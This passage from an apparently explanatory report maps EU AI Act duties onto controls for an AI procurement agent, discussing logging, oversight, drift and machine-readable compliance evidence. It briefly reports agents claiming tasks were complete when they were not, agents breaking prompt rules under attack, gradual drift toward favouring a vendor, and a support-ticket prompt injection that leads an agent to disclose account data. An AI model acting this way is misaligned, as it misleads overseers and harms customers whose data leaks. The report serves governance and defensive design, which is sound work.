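|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Shows an attempt to reduce a risk | Shows a control and its exact condition | Can explain the risk, the decision and who accepted what remains |
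| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Useful as an attachment | Useful as an attachment | The best fit, if it matches the system |
| Logging (Article 12) | None | None without the engine's log | None without links to the log |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Weak, because the agent may not ask | Shows when software stops for a person | Explains who decides and on what grounds |
| Robustness and security (Article 15) | Very weak | Good, if every call passes the check | Explains what needs protection |
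| Supplier agreements (Article 25) | None | Can list the permitted tools | Can define what the contract must secure |
| Substantial modification (Article 3(23)) | Edit history only | Edit history only | Can describe the changes planned in advance |

Article 9 comes closest to requiring a statement of an agent's limits. It requires providers to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the provider of an agent must specify which actions need a person's confirmation, which the agent may carry out alone, and when it must escalate. The authority section of an Agentic Delegation Policy covers much the same content. The Act doesn't prescribe a format, so a well-kept risk register could also contain this information.

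But Article 9 concerns harm to people, and the EUR 5,000 limit mostly protects the company's own money. A regulator would probably be more interested in the rule that the agent must rank freelancers fairly, which software is least able to enforce. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, doesn't address this. Nannini and colleagues note that the standard deals with risks to the organisation, whereas the Act deals with risks to people outside it.

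The technical documentation has to exist before the system goes on the market. For an agent, Nannini and colleagues would include its level of autonomy, whether it continues to learn, and the consequences of taking or not taking an action. A prompt contains the instruction to ask a manager, but usually not the reason for it or what happens if the manager is away.

Written requirements alone cannot satisfy the European Commission's *Article 12*, which requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The copy in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* adds that the recorded events must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after release. A record that names the order, the clause, its version and the decision would meet much of this requirement.

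How much more the log must record is disputed. Nannini and colleagues argue that it must allow someone to reconstruct why an agent abandoned one plan for another, and that the traces from frameworks such as LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen are not enough for this. This is a demanding reading of a provision about recording events, and a model's stated reason may not be the real one. Their claim that the log should not rely on the agent's own account is better supported, since agents have reported tasks as complete when the system's state showed otherwise.

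*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. The procurement log may show that a manager approved an order at 11:15, but not whether she had seen the competing quotes.

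Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively and intervene. Nannini and colleagues take this to mean that reviewing an action afterwards isn't enough if the action is irreversible and the remaining risk is unacceptable. They also consider a rule such as "all financial actions require approval" too coarse, because it treats a routine payment like a large one that might breach sanctions. They would have software adjust the oversight of each action based on current data.

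The EUR 5,000 limit is already less coarse than that, but it too applies regardless of who the vendor is. Adjusting it for every order would catch more risky purchases, but the head of procurement could no longer tell from clause A-2 which orders a manager will see. A compromise would be to keep the limit and add a few written exceptions, such as requiring approval for any order to a new vendor.

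Article 15 of the Act requires a system to resist outsiders' attempts to alter how it works. Nannini and colleagues therefore argue that a prompt instruction not to delete files "is not a security control", and that the tool interface should not offer deletion at all. This is an inference, because the Act doesn't mention prompts, but it is persuasive. In Shang and colleagues' tests, an agent with the rule in its prompt still broke it in about 15% of the hostile episodes.

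European standards may eventually settle some of these questions. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. In April 2026, the main standards for the Act were still drafts, with completion planned for the end of the year.

### Suppliers without a contract

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. For the procurement agent, the agreement with the supplier of the purchasing server could require the supplier to notify procurement before changing the maximum order value.

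But some agents look for tools while they work. Suppose the procurement agent needs to convert a price from dollars and finds a converter in a public registry. The company has no agreement with whoever runs the converter and may not know who that is. Nannini and colleagues point out that tool operators fall almost entirely outside the Act's categories, and that if they have no contract with the provider, the Act only encourages them to cooperate. The provider's assessment may then leave out tools the agent already uses.

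They say neither the draft standards nor any published guidance resolves this. For a high-risk agent, the simplest solution is to avoid the situation by letting it connect only to tools on a reviewed list. Software can enforce such a list, and its version history shows which tools the agent could use on a given day. The agent will sometimes have to stop because a harmless converter isn't on the list, but that seems acceptable when the alternative is using a tool from an unknown supplier.

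### When a change requires a new assessment

Before release, the provider of a high-risk system carries out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in that assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment.

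Lowering the approval limit from EUR 5,000 to EUR 3,000 probably wouldn't count, since it sends more orders to a person. Raising it to EUR 50,000 might, because it weakens human oversight. The provider could avoid much of this uncertainty by stating in the original documentation that the limit may vary between EUR 1,000 and EUR 10,000, and by testing the agent across that range. Changes within the range would then be planned. An edit history can show that the limit changed, but not that the assessment had allowed for the change.

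An agent's behaviour can also change without anyone editing a setting. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) describe a financial advice chatbot whose rate of invented answers rises from 4% to 9% when its owner updates the documents it searches. They say this isn't a substantial modification because the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. But the definition doesn't mention weights. If the chatbot is now too inaccurate to meet Article 15, the update could well count, and a provider that relied on their interpretation would be taking a risk.

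Unintended changes are harder to classify. Nannini and colleagues accept that an agent may choose among documented tools or use information from the current session, as long as the provider foresaw and tested this. They consider it a possible substantial modification if the model keeps learning after release in a way the assessment didn't cover. Gradual drift is the hardest case. For example, the procurement agent might remember that managers always approve one vendor and slowly begin to favour it, leaving no edit to review and no date for the change. The Commission's general guide to product rules helps little here because its test for software changes assumes separate updates.

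Testing every possible behaviour in advance isn't feasible either. With *k* tools and *n* steps, there are up to *kⁿ* paths, so ten tools and eight steps allow up to 100 million. Some rules can be enforced without testing every path. For example, a gate that checks every outgoing order covers all the paths that end in an order through that gate. But it can't detect that the agent has begun to favour a vendor, because each order may be valid.

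To handle drift, Nannini and colleagues recommend storing dated copies of the agent's tool list, memory and policies, and comparing the agent's current behaviour with its behaviour when it was assessed. If the difference exceeds a set threshold, the provider reassesses the system and follows a written procedure to decide whether the change is substantial. They don't propose a value for the threshold.

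They also claim that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot be placed on the EU market under current law. That is too strong, since the relevant duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest. The argument is reasonable once they apply, because a provider that can't tell whether its agent still behaves as assessed will struggle to show that the assessment is still valid.

### Would a policy engine and its log be enough?

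Kaptein and colleagues argue that deterministic policies, combined with a log that records the policy version, would meet or support several of these duties. Their claim is strongest for logging, because an auditor can use such a log to repeat each evaluation. The log may still miss a new kind of risk if no policy checks for it and the entries leave out the details that would reveal it.

The claim is weaker for risk management. Kaptein and colleagues say that the policies and the log satisfy the need for a documented and repeatable process, because anyone can reproduce each decision. But reproducing a decision shows only that the engine applied its rules consistently. If the company never considered that its ranking might disadvantage older freelancers, every decision could be reproduced and still no policy would check for that disadvantage.

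A pause for human approval helps with Article 14, but Kaptein and colleagues warn that sending every action to a person would satisfy the letter of the article and defeat its purpose. Fink adds, in a legal analysis cited by Nannini and colleagues, that the human overseer can become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. The procurement agent's log should therefore include the approval, what the manager saw and why she approved the order.

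For transparency and documentation, the engine checks that the agent has a registered purpose and risk class as well as an owner, but an engineer could pass the check by entering "misc." as the purpose. Kaptein and colleagues also count the log as technical documentation of the agent's behaviour. The log can't replace the documentation required before release, because the agent has no operating history at that point.

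Their example for Article 15 is a customer service agent that reads a support ticket containing hidden instructions and then discloses account data. The policy requires a check for personal data before the agent accesses any. However, as they define it, the policy only tests whether such a check appears earlier in the run, so an agent could run the check, follow the hidden instructions and still comply. A policy on who may receive the data would protect it better.

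The engine and its log are therefore useful evidence that particular controls worked. The provider still needs to explain separately why it chose those controls and which risks remain.

### Checks that produce evidence before each release

Paul and Nandy's Governance-as-Code tries to automate more of this work. It has 43 checks in six groups: data, output, human oversight, robustness, risk and logging. Software runs them while developers prepare a release, immediately before the release, and during use. Each check passes or fails and produces a record that names the relevant article of the Act.

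The Act requires "appropriate" robustness but gives no number, so Paul and Nandy calculate one:

```text
required rate = max(floor, claimed rate − tolerated drop)
```

Suppose the technical documentation claims that a system resists 95% of test attacks. If the provider tolerates a drop of 3 percentage points and the minimum for the field is 90%, the system has to resist at least 92%. The provider records all three numbers and their sources so that an auditor can challenge them. A provider that claims only 80% would still have to reach 90%. Until a European standard sets this minimum, the provider has to take it from a published benchmark and defend the choice.

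Paul and Nandy tried the checks on a high-risk financial advice chatbot and a lower-risk system that writes marketing texts. They report that the checks found all the problems that a manual expert audit had found, eight in the chatbot and four in the marketing system. One of the chatbot's problems was that none of the three edits the team had made to its prompt templates in eight weeks had led to a compliance review, although the team had kept every version.

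The chatbot audit took 18 hours with the checks and 72 hours by hand, or 75% less time. People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing failures the software flagged. The remaining four hours can hardly include writing 43 checks and hundreds of test questions, so a company with one agent might save little time in the first year. Paul and Nandy give no labour figure for the text generator and don't report false alarms. They also note that the results depend on their reading of the Act.

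Another finding depends on how a number is defined. The chatbot gave 12,000 answers a day, and people reviewed 50 of them. The software reported that this was far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. If that means finding at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, 59 reviews would be enough, so 50 is nearly sufficient. If it means estimating the share of bad answers to within 5 percentage points, the team needs about 370. An auditor can't tell which the provider meant if the record gives only "5%" and "95%".

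Neither system was an agent that placed orders or changed business records, but one group of checks would suit the procurement agent well. It sorts actions into those a person reviews before they happen, those a person reviews soon afterwards, and those people only sample. Large orders could go in the first category, small cancellable orders in the second, and catalogue searches in the third. Paul and Nandy caution that passing the checks shows only that a system meets the criteria somebody has encoded. The checks also depend on a lawyer having already decided whether the system is high-risk.

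### A common format for the evidence

If every company stores its evidence differently, an auditor has to learn a new format for each one. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) proposes using OSCAL, a format developed by the US standards agency NIST for security controls and their test results. A US government programme already requires OSCAL for cloud services. The paper adds 16 properties for AI, including the threshold, the reason for it, the risk it addresses, and whether a failure should block the system or only cause a warning.

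A control for the procurement agent could look like this in shortened form:

```yaml
control-id: A-2
props:
  - name: metric_key
    value: large_orders_without_approval
  - name: operator
    value: "=="
  - name: threshold
    value: "0"
  - name: threshold_justification
    value: clause A-2, version 3
  - name: lifecycle_phase
    value: monitoring
  - name: enforcement_mode
    value: block
```

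An engineer would have to write the function that counts the unapproved orders. The software for checks during operation doesn't exist yet either, because the current tool covers only checks before release. But the control links the clause to a test, and other programs could read the result.

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tested the format on a credit scoring model and on a system that identifies organs in medical scans. The credit model used a public dataset of 1,000 people and had to pass five checks. It failed the one on age, where its ratio was 0.286 and the minimum was 0.50. The software automatically created a risk entry and an open task for the failure. For the medical system, they report that the software produced 37 evaluation rows, but not how many passed.

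The credit example also shows that machine-readable evidence can contain an ordinary mistake. The results table gives the ratio for gender as 0.818, which passes the minimum of 0.80. The text gives rates of 27.68% for men and 35.16% for women, and a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The stated reason for the 0.80 threshold is a 1978 US employment guideline, which a European regulator might not accept for credit, but the format at least makes that reason easy to find and dispute.

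Cilla Ugarte and colleagues didn't test language models or agents, and the first author founded the company that develops the software. European authorities would also have to recognise the format before a provider could rely on them to accept it.

### Guidance written for agents

Data protection authorities have been more specific about agents than the Act. According to Nannini and colleagues, Spain's authority published 71 pages of guidance on agents in February 2026. The authority confirms that the company that decides why and how an agent processes personal data remains responsible, however independently the agent works. It also asks companies to separate an agent's memory by user and purpose, and to limit how long the agent keeps it. The Dutch authority issued a similar warning about responsibility the same month.

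Under the Spanish guidance, an agent without human oversight should not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and actions that affect people. A company could put this rule, which adapts Willison's "lethal trifecta", straight into an agent's requirements. For the procurement agent, the company could have a person approve the emails, or use one agent for the websites and another for the contracts. Splitting the work this way is effective only if the website agent can't pass hidden instructions to the contract agent.

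In the United States, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Nannini and colleagues report that its request for comments covers hidden instructions in outside content, manipulated data, agents that exploit loopholes in their goals, and governance controls. Identity management is one of six priority areas. Koch cites a NIST draft on the identity and authorisation of agents. This work could make it easier to establish which agent placed an order and on whose authority, but an identity standard wouldn't by itself determine where a company should record the EUR 5,000 limit.

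More general frameworks also leave open where to specify an agent's requirements. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues say that NIST's risk management framework and Singapore's Model Framework describe what organisations should assure but provide no executable format for the controls. Koch warns that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent has no meaningful controls at runtime. For example, a company could have an approved policy, a trained committee and a complete risk register while its procurement agent sends a EUR 7,200 order without asking anyone.
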